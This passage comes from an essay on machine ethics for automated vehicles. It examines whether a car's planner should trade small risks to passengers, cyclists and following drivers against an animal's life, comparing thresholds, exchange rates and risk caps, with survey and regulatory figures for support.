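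The argument for animals is that if a passenger may impose a small additional risk on others to get home ten minutes sooner, a car may impose the same risk to save a dog's life. Someone who accepts the first risk but not the second seems to value the dog's life less than ten minutes of a person's time.

A defender of the strict rule could argue that people may weigh human interests such as safety, time and money against each other, but that animals rank below all of them. This is consistent, but it makes the rule much harsher, because the car could not delay its passengers by even a second to save a dog, even on an empty road.

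The German ethics commission doesn't go so far, because it puts protecting highly developed animals before preventing simple damage to property. Suppose a passenger would rather arrive ten minutes late than pay for a scraped door. Then the dog's death is worse than the scrape by the commission's ranking, and the scrape is worse than the delay by the passenger's. Since avoiding the delay is enough to justify a small risk to people, saving the dog is too. The commission could reply that it ranked animals above property only for cases where nobody could get hurt. It would then have to explain why a dog's death stops being worse than a scraped door when there is a tiny risk to a third party.

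### Only unavoidable conflicts

Rule 7 applies only when harm has become unavoidable, so perhaps it was never meant for choices such as how fast to drive. This would answer the argument from consistency, because ordinary traffic would involve trade-offs and the strict ranking would apply only in an emergency.

But the dog example isn't an unavoidable conflict either. If the two risks are independent, hard braking leaves both the dog and the people unharmed about 70% of the time. A rule that applies only when harm is unavoidable doesn't forbid hard braking here, and it would rarely apply on a real road. If "conflict" instead includes any situation with some risk on both sides, the rule covers a car passing a cyclist near a hedgehog, and the original argument again applies in full.

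Confining the rule to emergencies would also make cars behave strangely. A planner chooses a new path several times a second. While the dog was far away, the planner would give its life some weight and might brake hard. Once a collision with either the dog or the car behind became unavoidable, the planner would give the dog's life no weight and might ease off the brakes, even though the value of that life had not changed.

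### Ranking outcomes instead of risks

A more promising reply is that "people before animals" ranks outcomes but doesn't settle how to compare the risks of those outcomes. Injuring a person is worse than killing any number of dogs, but it doesn't follow that a 0.1% chance of injuring a person is worse than a 95% chance of killing any number of dogs.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend a view of this kind, arguing that someone who would save one life before curing any number of headaches can still use ordinary expected-value calculations. Lee-Stronach explains in his thesis that curing each additional headache adds less value than curing the one before, so the total approaches a ceiling without reaching it. If the ceiling is 10 and saving a life is also worth 10, no number of headaches outweighs a life. But a charity with a 1% chance of saving a life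 scores 0.1, while one that is certain to cure many headaches may score about 5, in which case a donor should choose the second charity.

In *Absolutism and its Limits*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn also prefer a ceiling to infinite weights. They point out that if lives are infinitely more important than minor ailments, no number of minor ailments could outweigh even the smallest risk to a life, which they consider untenable.

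None of these philosophers discusses animals, but their method works for the dog. Let an injured person count as 10, let the total for all dogs approach 10 without reaching it, and let one dog's death count as 1. The expected harm for the three manoeuvres is then:

- Gentle braking: 0.95 × 1 + 0.0001 × 10 = 0.951
- Hard braking: 0.30 × 1 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.31
- Swerving: 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.55

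Hard braking comes out best, even though one injured person still counts as worse than any number of dead dogs. The values and probabilities are both invented, but they show that a strict ranking of outcomes doesn't require a strict ranking of risks.

Cars make the same choice over and over, which causes a problem. If the planner treats each encounter separately, it brakes hard every time. After 10,000 encounters, the fleet has probably injured about ten people and killed 3,000 dogs, when it could have injured one person and killed 9,500 dogs. The second result ranks higher, so the planner has produced the worse outcome by its own standard, even though each decision was correct. If the planner instead keeps a running total, each dog counts for less than the last, and a dog that runs out in the evening is less likely to be spared than one that ran out in the morning.

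Lee-Stronach sees the same problem for a donor who receives a second sum of money after spending the first on curing headaches. If the headaches already cured count, curing more is worth almost nothing and the donor should switch to saving a life. If they don't count, the donor should cure headaches again. He finds it implausible either that past actions always count or that they never do, and looks for a principled position in between. The question hardly matters for a single driver who meets a dog once in ten years, but a company that writes one policy for thousands of cars can't avoid it.

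Martin Smith's simpler objection is that the ceiling gives different weights to different people's wellbeing. With dogs, the thousandth death would count for far less than the first, although it is just as bad for the dog. The reply therefore shows that someone can rank people strictly above animals without applying strict priority to every small risk, but its way of weighing the risks is hard to justify for a fleet.

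### Differences too small to measure

Engineers can't estimate the risk of hard braking very precisely, because sensors are imperfect and crash records are coarse. An engineer might therefore treat two manoeuvres as tied whenever the difference in risk to people is smaller than the software can reliably estimate. The dog would then count quite often, and the second premise of the argument would be false.

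Many philosophers have defended absolute moral rules in a similar way. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists eight works, including one by Lee-Stronach, that preserve such rules by ignoring sufficiently small chances of breaking them. Lee-Stronach defends the practice because real decision-makers have limited abilities, but admits that a more capable one might be able to account for extremely small probabilities, which would bring the original problem back. On the road, this would mean that dogs lose protection as sensors improve. A car with poor sensors would brake for a dog because it couldn't distinguish the risks, but a car with better sensors would run the dog over.

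Being unsure of two estimates also doesn't make them equal. The figures 0.01% and 0.1% may both be wrong, but there is still better reason to think that hard braking is more dangerous than gentle braking. And small differences in risk, each treated as a tie, can add up to a detectable one. If there were a hundred levels of braking between gentle and hard, each adding a risk too small to detect, every level would tie with the next, and the dog's interest would break each tie in favour of braking a little harder. The planner would end up choosing hard braking, which is detectably riskier than gentle braking. An engineer could prevent this by comparing every manoeuvre with the safest one, but would then have to choose how large a difference to ignore, which is a moral choice as well as a technical one.

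Martin Smith also thinks that some risks are small enough to ignore, but he would judge them by how abnormal the harm would be, not how probable. On one natural reading, the risk of a neck injury to a belted passenger in a moderate stop might then be negligible, because something unusual would have to go wrong, while the risk of a collision with a tailgating lorry would not be negligible. This fits the way many drivers think. But a planner would need some measure of what is normal in traffic, and an injury can be abnormal in each case yet happen regularly across a large fleet.

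### Causing harm and risking it

Perhaps the rule forbids injuring people for the sake of animals but doesn't cover merely risking injury. Braking hard for a dog would then usually not break the rule, because it usually injures nobody.

Philosophers have argued about absolute prohibitions under risk for decades, using quite different cases. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) made one of them well known. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. Jackson and Smith assume that an absolutist would forbid the shot if he isn't. Someone who thinks it always wrong to kill an innocent person then has to decide how small the chance of innocence must be before shooting is permissible.

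Huemer sets out three possible answers and extends them to strict rankings in general. Each has a counterpart for the dog:

- Any chance of breaking the prohibition is too much. All three manoeuvres are then wrong, including gentle braking.
- Only certainty is too much. The car may then swerve with a 99% chance of injuring the cyclist, provided that it saves enough dogs.
- There is a cut-off. Below it, a large enough benefit can justify the risk, and above it nothing can. With a cut-off of 0.15%, the car may brake hard but may not swerve.

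The cut-off is the best of these, but it leads to a paradox. Suppose one hard stop carries a risk of 0.1%, and a second stop for another dog a street later carries the same risk. Each risk is below the cut-off, but the combined risk of almost 0.2% is above it. The car may make either stop whether or not it makes the other, but it may not make both. Jackson and Smith raised this objection to cut-offs. Lee-Stronach illustrates it with a doctor treating two patients, and Huemer with criminal trials. A court system that convicts only when guilt is almost certain will still punish some innocent people over millions of trials, so a limit on the total risk would forbid all punishment. A limit on a fleet's total risk would likewise soon forbid braking for dogs.

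Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, defended theories based on individual rights against Jackson and Smith. As Lee-Stronach explains their view, only individuals have rights, and the risks to two people don't add up to a violation of anyone's rights. The doctor may therefore treat both patients as long as neither faces too high a risk.

This helps with pedestrians on different streets, but not with a passenger who sits through both stops. If the 0.1% is her risk of injury at each stop, her chance of at least one injury over a hundred stops is nearly 10%. Lee-Stronach makes a similar point about a patient who needs three risky treatments. Whether the treatments break the rule depends on whether we count them as one action or three, which seems a poor basis for deciding what the doctor may do.

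Huemer's objection is more damaging. Suppose the cut-off is 10%, and a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, or by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. Since no inhabitant faces more than a 10% risk, the theory favours destroying a city. A car could face a smaller version of this choice. With a cut-off of 0.15%, the rule would forbid exposing one cyclist to a 0.16% risk of injury but allow exposing each of fifty people at a bus stop to a 0.14% risk, even though the expected number of injuries would be more than forty times as high.

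Some philosophers would appeal to intention instead. Under the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even if it would be wrong to intend that harm. A car that brakes for a dog isn't designed to hurt its passenger, and the dog's survival doesn't depend on her getting hurt. But the same is true of the cyclist when the car swerves, so intention alone can't explain why a 0.1% risk might be acceptable and a 5% risk is not. Defenders of the doctrine usually add that the harm must be proportionate to the good. That is sensible, but it requires weighing the person's risk against the dog's life, which strict priority was supposed to rule out.

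### Accepting that animals never count

The remaining option is to accept that animals never count and reject the judgement that a car should sometimes brake hard for a dog. That judgement may be unreliable. Lee-Stronach mentions psychological evidence that people give small probabilities too much weight and mistake what is vivid for what is likely. A dog in the headlights is more vivid than nine additional injuries spread over 10,000 encounters. Over a million encounters, hard braking would injure 900 more people than gentle braking, and those people could fairly object to being hurt for the sake of other people's dogs.

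This reply is good with the figures in the table. It is much weaker if hard braking adds only one injury in a million encounters, because the choice is then between one injury and 650,000 dead dogs. Seeing those totals makes strict priority look worse. The psychological evidence doesn't clearly favour the rule either. If people overweight small probabilities, they may also worry too much about a one-in-a-million risk to a passenger.

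Accepting the conclusion would also undo part of the German commission's own scheme. The scheme protects highly developed animals before property only if personal injury can be ruled out, which is never quite possible on a road with people on it. If any risk of injury were enough to deny the animal that protection, the commission's chapter on animal welfare would almost never affect what a car does. The commission's members more likely expected engineers to treat some risks as practically zero.

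Huemer's solution is to give up absolute priority and assign each reason a finite weight. If the certainty of harming someone counts against an action with weight W, a probability p of harming them counts against it with weight p × W. He adds that W can be so large that only extreme circumstances outweigh it, and he doubts that any evidence favors absolute rules over moderate ones like this. Someone who thought one human injury worse than the deaths of 100,000 dogs would still brake gently given the figures in the table, but would brake hard once the added risk fell to one in a million.

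## Three ways to let small risks count: thresholds, exchange rates and risk caps

Huemer's finite weight amounts to an exchange rate. A designer decides how many animal deaths equal one human injury or death, and the planner adds up the harms. A designer who dislikes such sums could use a threshold, so that the planner ignores very small differences in risk to people. Another option is a risk cap, a fixed upper limit on the risk to a person that any manoeuvre may carry. With suitable numbers, all three lead to hard braking in the example of the dog, the cyclist and the car behind, but they give wrong answers in different cases.

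### Treating nearly equal risks as equal

Suppose the planner treats two manoeuvres as equally safe for people whenever their risks of injuring someone differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, and then picks whichever is better for the dog. Gentle braking (0.01%) and hard braking (0.1%) differ by 0.09 points, so the car brakes hard for the dog's sake. Swerving carries a 5% risk, far outside the threshold, so the car doesn't swerve. Most people would probably be content with both results.

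With other figures, the same instruction has no answer:

| Manoeuvre | Chance of injuring a person | Chance of killing the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Light braking | 0 | 90% |
| Medium braking | 0.15% | 50% |
| Full braking | 0.3% | 10% |

Medium braking beats light braking, because the 0.15-point difference is below the threshold and the dog is better off. Full braking beats medium braking for the same reason. But full and light braking differ by 0.3 points, which is above the threshold, so people's safety takes priority and light braking beats full braking. Every manoeuvre therefore loses to one of the others. A program that compared them in pairs would still return a result, but it would always choose the manoeuvre it considered last. If it compared light with medium and then the winner with full, it would choose full braking. If it compared medium with full first, it would choose light braking.

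Measuring risk from the safest manoeuvre removes the cycle. The planner accepts anything within 0.2 points of the safest option and then picks the best of these for the dog, which gives medium braking. But the choice now depends on options that the car doesn't take. If light braking is left out, medium braking becomes the safest option, full braking is only 0.15 points riskier, and the car brakes fully. Planners consider only a sample of possible paths, so they could leave out light braking by accident. This is odd, but a designer could probably accept it.

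A more serious problem is that added risks to people carry no weight below the threshold. Suppose a manoeuvre adds 0.19 points to the risk of injuring someone and lowers the dog's chance of dying from 95% to 94.9%. Over 10,000 encounters, it would injure 19 more people and save ten dogs. The rule would still favour the manoeuvre, which is absurd for one that began as "people before animals". A smaller threshold would reduce the problem but couldn't remove it. To permit hard braking in the original example, the threshold has to be above 0.09 points, and the planner could then accept nine more injuries in 10,000 encounters to save one dog.

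### The dispute over ignoring very small risks

Under what risk analysts call the *de minimis* principle, a decision-maker may ignore risks that are small enough. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that the principle has no place in rational decisions.

They start from the philosopher Martin Peterson's criticism of the usual ways of deciding which risks are small enough to ignore. A specific threshold, such as a lifetime risk of one in a million, is arbitrary because nobody can explain why a risk of 1.00001 in a million deserves different treatment. Ignoring harms that nobody could detect is also a poor rule. Peterson borrows an example from Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, in which several substances each add half a percentage point to people's risk of dying. Doctors can identify the victims if the risk was close to zero before, but not if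 it was already 10%, although just as many additional people die. Likewise, injuries caused by braking for dogs would be noticeable in a town with few rear-end collisions but undetectable in the statistics of a city with thousands.

Peterson himself proposes a vague limit, with clear cases on either side. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that any limit, vague or sharp, has to depend on how many people are exposed, which leads to their main argument. A robotaxi company might operate in fifty cities, with a thousand dog encounters a year in each. If braking hard instead of gently adds 0.09 percentage points to the risk of injury in each encounter, it causes 0.9 more injuries a year in one city and 45 more in all fifty. If the company applies its threshold to each encounter separately, it ignores 45 injuries that are almost sure to happen. If it applies the threshold to everyone affected over time,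 it has to predict their total risk, including the risk from whatever else will endanger them in later years. Lundgren and Stefánsson think no real decision-maker could do this. Their example is a regulator judging a new chemical, who would need to know which other chemicals people will introduce later.

A car company is in a better position than that regulator because it has records of its own driving and can estimate fairly well how many animals its cars will meet next year. But this doesn't justify the threshold, because the main attraction of ignoring small risks is that it saves the trouble of calculating them, and a company that has already worked out the totals might as well weigh them.

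Their other objection concerns choices where ignoring the risk gains nothing. Suppose a committee must choose between two playground paints that differ only in that one very slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a rare condition. If that risk falls below the threshold, the principle counts the paints as equally good, although the harmless one is plainly better. Similarly, two paths for a car might be equally dangerous for the dog, but one slightly more dangerous for a cyclist. An engineer can make the planner break exact ties in favour of human safety, but that would not prevent the trade of 19 people for ten dogs.

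Terje Aven and Seif answered that the de minimis principle is useful for handling risk in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) replied in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, points out that people ignore small risks every day, and defends the practice by arguing that a harm is negligible if it would be abnormal. Lundgren and Stefánsson objected to that version too. Smith's reply, *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, also suggests ways to modify it. Using abnormality as the test has a drawback for cars, because some of the worst crashes are also the most abnormal. A pile-up on black ice in May is abnormal because it needs a special explanation, but a planner with data showing the ice should still take that risk into account.

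Everyday habits may not support thresholds. In his paper on lexical priority, Smith mentions that many of us would drive to a pharmacy to fetch painkillers for a friend, although the trip could end in a fatal accident. Such drivers may be ignoring the risk, but they may instead have accepted it, meaning that they would admit it exists and think the errand worth it. Lundgren and Stefánsson insist on this distinction and object only to ignoring risks. Someone who takes a medicine despite its side effects has weighed them, and would choose an equally good medicine without them. A car that brakes for a dog could weigh the danger to people in the same way, but this requires some measure of how much danger a dog's life is worth.

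### Counting dogs against injuries

Sütfeld and colleagues' question about a dog and a 5% risk is the simplest example. If the dog will almost certainly die unless a person faces a 5% chance of injury, the break-even point is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20 dogs' deaths to one injury. A designer should spare the dog if they count an injury as equal to fewer than 20 dogs' deaths, but not if they count it as equal to more.

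In general, let k be the number of dogs' deaths that equal one injury. The planner gives each manoeuvre a score, the chance of killing the dog plus k times the chance of injuring a person, and picks the lowest. For the three manoeuvres in the original example, the scores at three different rates are:

| Manoeuvre | k = 3 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle braking | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.05 |
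| Hard braking | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| Swerving | 0.20 | 5.05 | 50.05 |

The values of k at which the car's choice changes come from dividing the reduction in the dog's risk by the increase in risk to people. Swerving instead of braking hard lowers the dog's chance of dying by 25 percentage points and raises the risk to people by 4.9 points, so swerving is better only if k is below about 5. Braking hard instead of gently lowers the dog's chance of dying by 65 points and raises the risk to people by 0.09 points, so braking hard is better than braking gently if k is below about 722. Above that, the car brakes gently.

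The range is wide enough that someone who thinks an injury is as bad as ten dogs' deaths would program the same manoeuvre as someone who thinks it is as bad as 700, despite their large disagreement about a dog's value. A designer who finds 900 more injuries in a million encounters unacceptable, even to save 650,000 dogs, can set k above 722 without returning to strict priority, because the car would still brake hard for a dog when the risk of injury was small enough.

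An exchange rate cannot produce the cycle, because it gives every manoeuvre a single score and the scores can be ranked. In that example, each step from light to medium to full braking causes 15 more injuries and saves 4,000 more dogs per 10,000 encounters, or about 267 dogs per injury, so if the first step is worth taking, the second is too. An exchange rate also rules out injuring 19 people to save ten dogs, unless a dog's life counts for more than an injury.

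### Goodall's proposal and the price of a statistical life

Goodall's 2016 paper recommends this kind of calculation, which he calls risk management, for all automated driving. He argues that it is transparent, because investigators could trace how the car reached its decision after a crash, and that engineers could then adjust the numbers. Risk management also always produces some action, whereas fixed rules may conflict and leave the car able only to stop. He criticizes a proposal by Gerdes and Thornton in which a car avoids pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Such a car might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle, when it could have slowed down and had a minor collision.

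Goodall suggests using the values that governments use to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. One of these is the value of a statistical life, the total amount that a large group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that add up to one death prevented. The US Coast Guard explains a value of $13.2 million by saying that people might ask for $132 to face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and warns that the value is not the price of any particular person. Goodall cited US Department of Transportation values of $9.4 million per life and $13.30 per hour of a traveller's time. At those rates, ten minutes of one person's time is worth the same as a 1 in 4.2 million risk of a death. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in its March 2026 version, gives $14.2 million per life for analyses with a base year of 2025.

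A similar figure exists for dogs. For *Monetizing Bowser* (2019), Carlson, Haeder and colleagues surveyed 4,682 American dog owners in May 2018. They asked each owner to imagine a new canine flu with a 12% chance of killing the dog within a year, and a vaccine that would lower the chance to 2%. Each owner saw one price, drawn at random between $5 and $3,000, and said whether they would pay it. They counted a yes only if the owner was at least 8 out of 10 certain. The researchers recommended a value of $10,000 per statistical dog life, which corresponds to paying about $1,000 for the vaccine.

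The department's value for a human life in 2018 was $10.5 million, so the two figures imply 1,050 dogs' deaths to one human death. The US Department of Transportation's *TIGER BCA Resource Guide* values injuries as fractions of a life, and FMCSA's *Crash Costs Methodology 2025 Update* (2026), from the federal agency that regulates lorries and buses, still uses fractions of this kind. Multiplying them by 1,050 gives a rate for each grade of injury, and so a choice among the three manoeuvres:

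| Injury | Fraction of a life | Dogs' deaths per injury | Manoeuvre with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | 3 | Swerving |
| Moderate | 0.047 | 49 | Hard braking |
| Serious | 0.105 | 110 | Hard braking |
| Severe | 0.266 | 279 | Hard braking |
| Critical | 0.593 | 623 | Hard braking |
| Fatal | 1 | 1,050 | Gentle braking |

Each row assumes that everyone who gets hurt suffers the same grade of injury. A real swerve towards a cyclist could cause any grade, so a planner would have to average over them. The rates are also uncertain. Dividing the department's 2025 value by the same $10,000 gives 1,420 dogs to a human death and 842 to a critical injury. The second rate would make gentle braking the answer for critical injuries, although this calculation mixes dollars from different years.

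The larger problem is that the two values measure different things. The human figure reflects how much people care about their own survival, while the dog figure reflects how much owners care about their dogs. The dog figure therefore leaves out the dog's own interest in living, and it would be zero for a stray that nobody wants. It also doesn't help with valuing deer or hedgehogs. Carlson and colleagues urge caution in using it for anything other than regulating small risks. For self-driving cars, the table mainly shows that ordinary economic methods, which nobody designed to favour animals, support braking hard for a dog unless the likely injury is very grave.

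### When enough dogs outweigh a person

Any finite exchange rate implies that enough animal deaths outweigh a human death. If one human death counts as much as 1,050 dogs' deaths, a car that is certain to kill either one person or 1,051 dogs should kill the person. Most people would reject that conclusion, and many would say that anyone who accepts it has misunderstood what a person is.

No single car will meet 1,051 dogs at once. A lorry full of chickens comes closer, depending on how much a chicken counts. A designer could set the exchange rate so high that no herd or lorryload could reach it. But a whole fleet does encounter animals in large numbers, and someone who says that no number of dogs could justify an injury must reject a policy of braking hard for dogs as firmly as they would reject injuring a person to save many dogs at once.

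Goodall notes that the value of a statistical life was never meant for cases where death is fairly certain. Paying the department's figure of $9.4 million doesn't entitle anyone to kill somebody, and rescuers don't consult it when miners are trapped underground. As a possible way out, he suggests that the weight of a human life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely. An injury might count as 500 dogs' deaths when its probability is 0.1% and as a million when it is certain. The car would then brake hard for one dog but would never drive into a person to save a thousand dogs.

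This matches how most people feel, but it is hard to defend to the people who get hurt. A thousand encounters with a 0.1% risk produce about one injury, and the injured person is hurt just as badly as if the risk had been high. The steep weight would also make the planner choose to expose a thousand people to a 0.1% risk each rather than one person to a 50% risk, even though this would cause twice as many injuries on average. The idea is reasonable as a reflection of society's preferences, which is how Goodall presents it, but those preferences could be wrong.

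### Who may set the rate

Critics also object that nobody, least of all a car company, has the authority to decide that a person's injury equals 700 dogs' deaths. Their discomfort is understandable, but a car's behaviour implies an exchange rate even if nobody writes one down. If a car brakes hard for a dog at a 0.1% risk to people but refuses at 1%, it implies a range of possible rates. Strict priority for people implies an infinite rate, and a model trained on recorded driving implies a range that nobody chose.

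One answer is to let owners decide. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, describes a proposal by Sandberg and Bradshaw-Martin that a car should reflect its owner's morals and that owners should be free to change the setting. He doubts it would work as intended. Most buyers know little moral philosophy, and people tend to keep the default setting, so the manufacturer's choice would probably prevail. An owner's setting would also expose other drivers to risks they had no say in.

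Surveys of public opinion could set the exchange rate, but the results may be objectionable. Goodall mentions surveys in which people valued the lives of older pedestrians less. An engineer could not use those values without breaking the profession's code against age discrimination. People surveyed about animals might likewise value Labradors highly and foxes hardly at all.

That leaves public bodies, which already set such rates and have to defend them. Carlson and colleagues report that American food regulators, in a rule on animal feed, once valued preventing illness in a pet dog or cat at $2,434, while admitting that the basis was doubtful. Values for human life are more disputed. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value a child's life at twice an adult's. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the commission withdrew the policy in February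 2026 and returned to a single value for all ages. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who had told the commission there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. The episode shows that an agency can get such a number wrong, but also that critics could find the number, attack it and see it changed, which they couldn't have done with a weight hidden in a learned model.

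### A fixed limit on the risk to people

A risk cap avoids most of the arithmetic. The car may protect an animal with any manoeuvre that carries no more than, say, a 0.15% chance of injuring a person. Under that cap it may brake hard but not swerve, however many dogs are in the road. Some planning systems already use a maximum acceptable risk, although their designers had people's journeys in mind, not animals.

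The designer still has to specify how much people's safety counts when the risk is below the cap. If it counts for nothing, the cap has the same flaw as the threshold, and the car may accept a 0.14% risk to people instead of a 0.01% risk for a trivial improvement in the dog's chances. A cap therefore works best when combined with an exchange rate for risks below it.

A risk cap can allow one option and forbid another that is almost identical. Suppose the cap is 0.15% and hard braking carries exactly that risk. In a million encounters, hard braking injures 1,500 people, compared with 100 for gentle braking, and saves 650,000 dogs. The cap allows this, but it would forbid hard braking if the risk were 0.1501%, which means one more injury per million encounters. Barrington identifies the general difficulty for views like this, which is that if some benefit outweighs a small risk, a larger benefit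 should be able to outweigh a slightly larger risk.

Defenders can answer that all legal limits work this way. A driver at 51 km/h in a 50 zone is hardly more dangerous than one at 50, but a fixed limit is easy to follow and enforce. They can also say that a cap reflects how much risk anyone may demand that a single person take, and that this amount doesn't grow with the number of dogs. A cyclist who may refuse a 1% risk for one dog may also refuse it for fifty. On this view, the jump is acceptable because the cap gives each person a guarantee.

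The cap gives odd results on dangerous roads. If the road is icy, gentle braking might carry a 0.2% risk and hard braking 0.21%, so both are over the limit. When no path stays within the limit, the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues ignores speed and comfort and minimises risk alone. Since its measure of harm covers only people, it would brake gently to avoid the extra 0.01 percentage points, and the dog would probably die. On a dry road, the cap would have allowed an increase nine times as large. Capping the risk that a manoeuvre adds to the safest option would avoid this, but that is just the threshold approach with the safest option as the baseline.

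Permitted risks also add up, as they do with any cut-off. A passenger who sits through ten hard stops has borne far more risk than the cap allows for one, though the car never broke the limit. A designer could apply the cap to the whole trip instead. Braking for the first dog would then use up most of the allowance, and the car would have to run over the second, unless the passenger had made a stop in between and so begun a new trip.

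Radiation protection has dealt with a similar problem. Goodall, following Hansson, notes that its guidelines combine a general effort to weigh risks against benefits with a dose limit for each individual. Workers can wear badges that record their exposure, so the limit applies to a person over time, however the work is divided. A robotaxi company could keep such a record for a regular passenger, but not for a cyclist who rides past several companies' cars every day. For her, only a limit on each manoeuvre would work.

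### Who bears the added risk

So far "a person" has meant anyone, but it matters a good deal who might get hurt. Goodall points out that the value of a statistical life does not account for this. He describes a patent for a car in the middle lane that moves away from a large truck on one side and towards a small car on the other, because a crash with the small car would be less severe. This lowers the total risk, but over millions of miles truck drivers have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars have slightly more, without having been consulted.

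To reveal such transfers, Goodall quotes seven questions from Hansson, including whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, whether they had any say, whether they know about it and whether the decision-maker profits from exposing them. When a car brakes for a dog, the dog and its owner benefit. The manufacturer makes the decision and may profit from a reputation for sparing pets, but the braking puts none of them in danger.

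Of the people a car puts at risk, the passenger has most plausibly agreed to it. She chose to ride, and the company can tell her beforehand how its cars treat animals. Many passengers would want the car to brake for an animal, and some would be upset if it didn't. But American common law generally doesn't require bystanders to take any risk to rescue even another person. Goodall, in a paper on the duty to act, finds no settled level for the risk a car may impose on its passengers to protect a pedestrian. Whatever the level is, it should be lower for a dog, unless the passenger has chosen otherwise.

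Her agreement doesn't cover the driver behind, who may bear most of the danger in a hard stop. In Goodall's example, a car brakes for a deer that may move off on its own, and the truck driver behind may not notice the braking in time. That driver probably can't see the animal to anticipate the stop. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) reports that other road users generally perceive a different risk from the one the car perceives, and that accounting for their view changes how the car drives. It drives more cautiously when its plans are unclear to others. For a dog on the verge, that would mean slowing early and gradually, which protects everybody and often makes the choice unnecessary.

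On the other hand, the driver behind is supposed to keep his distance. Geisslinger and colleagues let their planner give less weight, though never zero, to risks borne by the road users who caused them, for example by breaking traffic rules. Suppose the whole risk in the braking example falls on a tailgater and the planner gives it half weight. The break-even point between hard and gentle braking doubles, from about 722 dogs per injury to about 1,444. A car with the rate set at 1,000 dogs per injury would brake gently in front of a careful driver and hard in front of a tailgater. That seems fair to the tailgater, but not to a child in his back seat.

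Pedestrians and cyclists gain nothing from the manoeuvre, had no part in the decision and have no bodywork to protect them. The German commission's Rule 9, which protects those who take no part in creating traffic risks, supports a much lower cap for someone on the pavement than for a passenger. The cap can't be zero, since even gentle braking carries some risk, and forbidding any added risk would restore strict priority for humans on every street with a pedestrian. A tenth of the passenger's cap would be possible, though choosing that fraction is as much a matter of judgement as setting the passenger's cap.

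### What remains of the original rule

A threshold keeps the strict order of people before animals whenever the options clearly differ in their risk to people. When the difference is below the threshold, the order is reversed, because the slightest advantage to an animal then outweighs a small but real danger to a person. A threshold may do little harm as a shortcut for differences too small for the sensors to resolve, but it is the weakest of the three approaches as a principle.

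Under an exchange rate, people matter far more than animals, but enough animals can outweigh a person. It is the only one of the three approaches in which every risk to a person, however small, counts against a manoeuvre. How strongly it favours people depends on the number chosen, so it needs a public body willing to publish that number and take responsibility for it.

A cap keeps the part of the rule that people care about most: a car may never put someone in serious danger to save animals, however many there are. With an exchange rate below the cap, the planner would brake hard for the dog, but it would not make the swerve or injure 19 people to save ten dogs. The jump at the limit would remain, and passengers and bystanders would still need different limits.

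None of the three methods guarantees that sparing animals will never harm a person. If a fleet accepts even a one-in-a-million risk of injuring a person each time it spares a dog, it will eventually injure someone who would otherwise have been unharmed.

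## What people choose between humans and animals, and how they treat risk

A regulator required to publish an exchange rate between animals and people would probably want to know what the public thinks. Researchers have collected millions of judgments on which people or animals a car should spare, but almost always in scenarios where one side is certain to die. Other researchers have varied the odds, but in choices between people. Neither kind of study covers the question about a dog and a 5% risk.

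### One number for each obstacle

Sütfeld and colleagues recruited 105 people, 76 of them men. Most were university students or visitors to a philosophy conference. Each participant put on a virtual-reality headset and sat at the wheel of a simulated car on a suburban road. Fog hid the road ahead until two obstacles appeared, one in each lane. The participant picked a lane with the arrow keys and could not brake. The 17 obstacles included objects, animals, adults, children and groups. In some trials, one lane was empty. Everyone made nine choices with four seconds to decide and nine with one second.

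The researchers fitted a value-of-life model to the pooled choices. It turns the difference between two obstacles' values into a probability that people will spare one and hit the other. If obstacle A has the value a and obstacle B the value b:

probability of sparing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b − a))

When two obstacles have equal values, the model predicts that people will spare each one 50% of the time. They should spare the higher-valued one 73% of the time if the values differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. In the slower trials, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, so the model predicts that people would spare the boy 65.5% of the time. The full model also allows for lane preferences. Participants with four seconds to decide were slightly reluctant to change lanes, but this affected their choices only when the two obstacles had similar values.

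The model correctly predicted 91.6% of the slower choices and 80.8% of the faster ones that the researchers had held back for testing. A more flexible model, which gave each of the 153 possible pairs its own number, did slightly worse, with 89.3% and 78.8%. The flexible model can represent circular preferences, and in the slower trials it ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer and the deer above the goat. But there were only 909 slower choices, about six per pair, so this circle may well be due to chance.

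A much simpler model sorted everything into five categories (empty lane, objects, animals, people and groups). It predicted 91.2% of the slower choices, as well as the model with a separate value for each obstacle. Knowing whether an animal was a dog or a boar therefore hardly improved the predictions, although the dog had the highest value of any animal. The experiment included too few choices between animals to show whether ordinary people share the German commission's distinction between "highly developed" animals and the rest.

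The 91.6% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because many of the pairs were easy, such as a child and an inanimate object, and a model's success on easy pairs doesn't show how well it predicts hard ones. The researchers also excluded three people whose choices contradicted the model more than half the time. Keeping them would have lowered the accuracy by roughly one to three percentage points. Since the model pools everyone's choices, it also can't distinguish a population unsure about dogs from one split between people who love them and people who don't.

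Participants made more errors under time pressure. If one lane was empty and a participant still hit the obstacle in the other, they had almost certainly pressed the wrong key. This happened in 2.8% of such trials with four seconds to decide and in 12.0% with one second. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that software may be preferable to a human when time is short. That is a reasonable conclusion about slips, but it doesn't settle which values the software should have.

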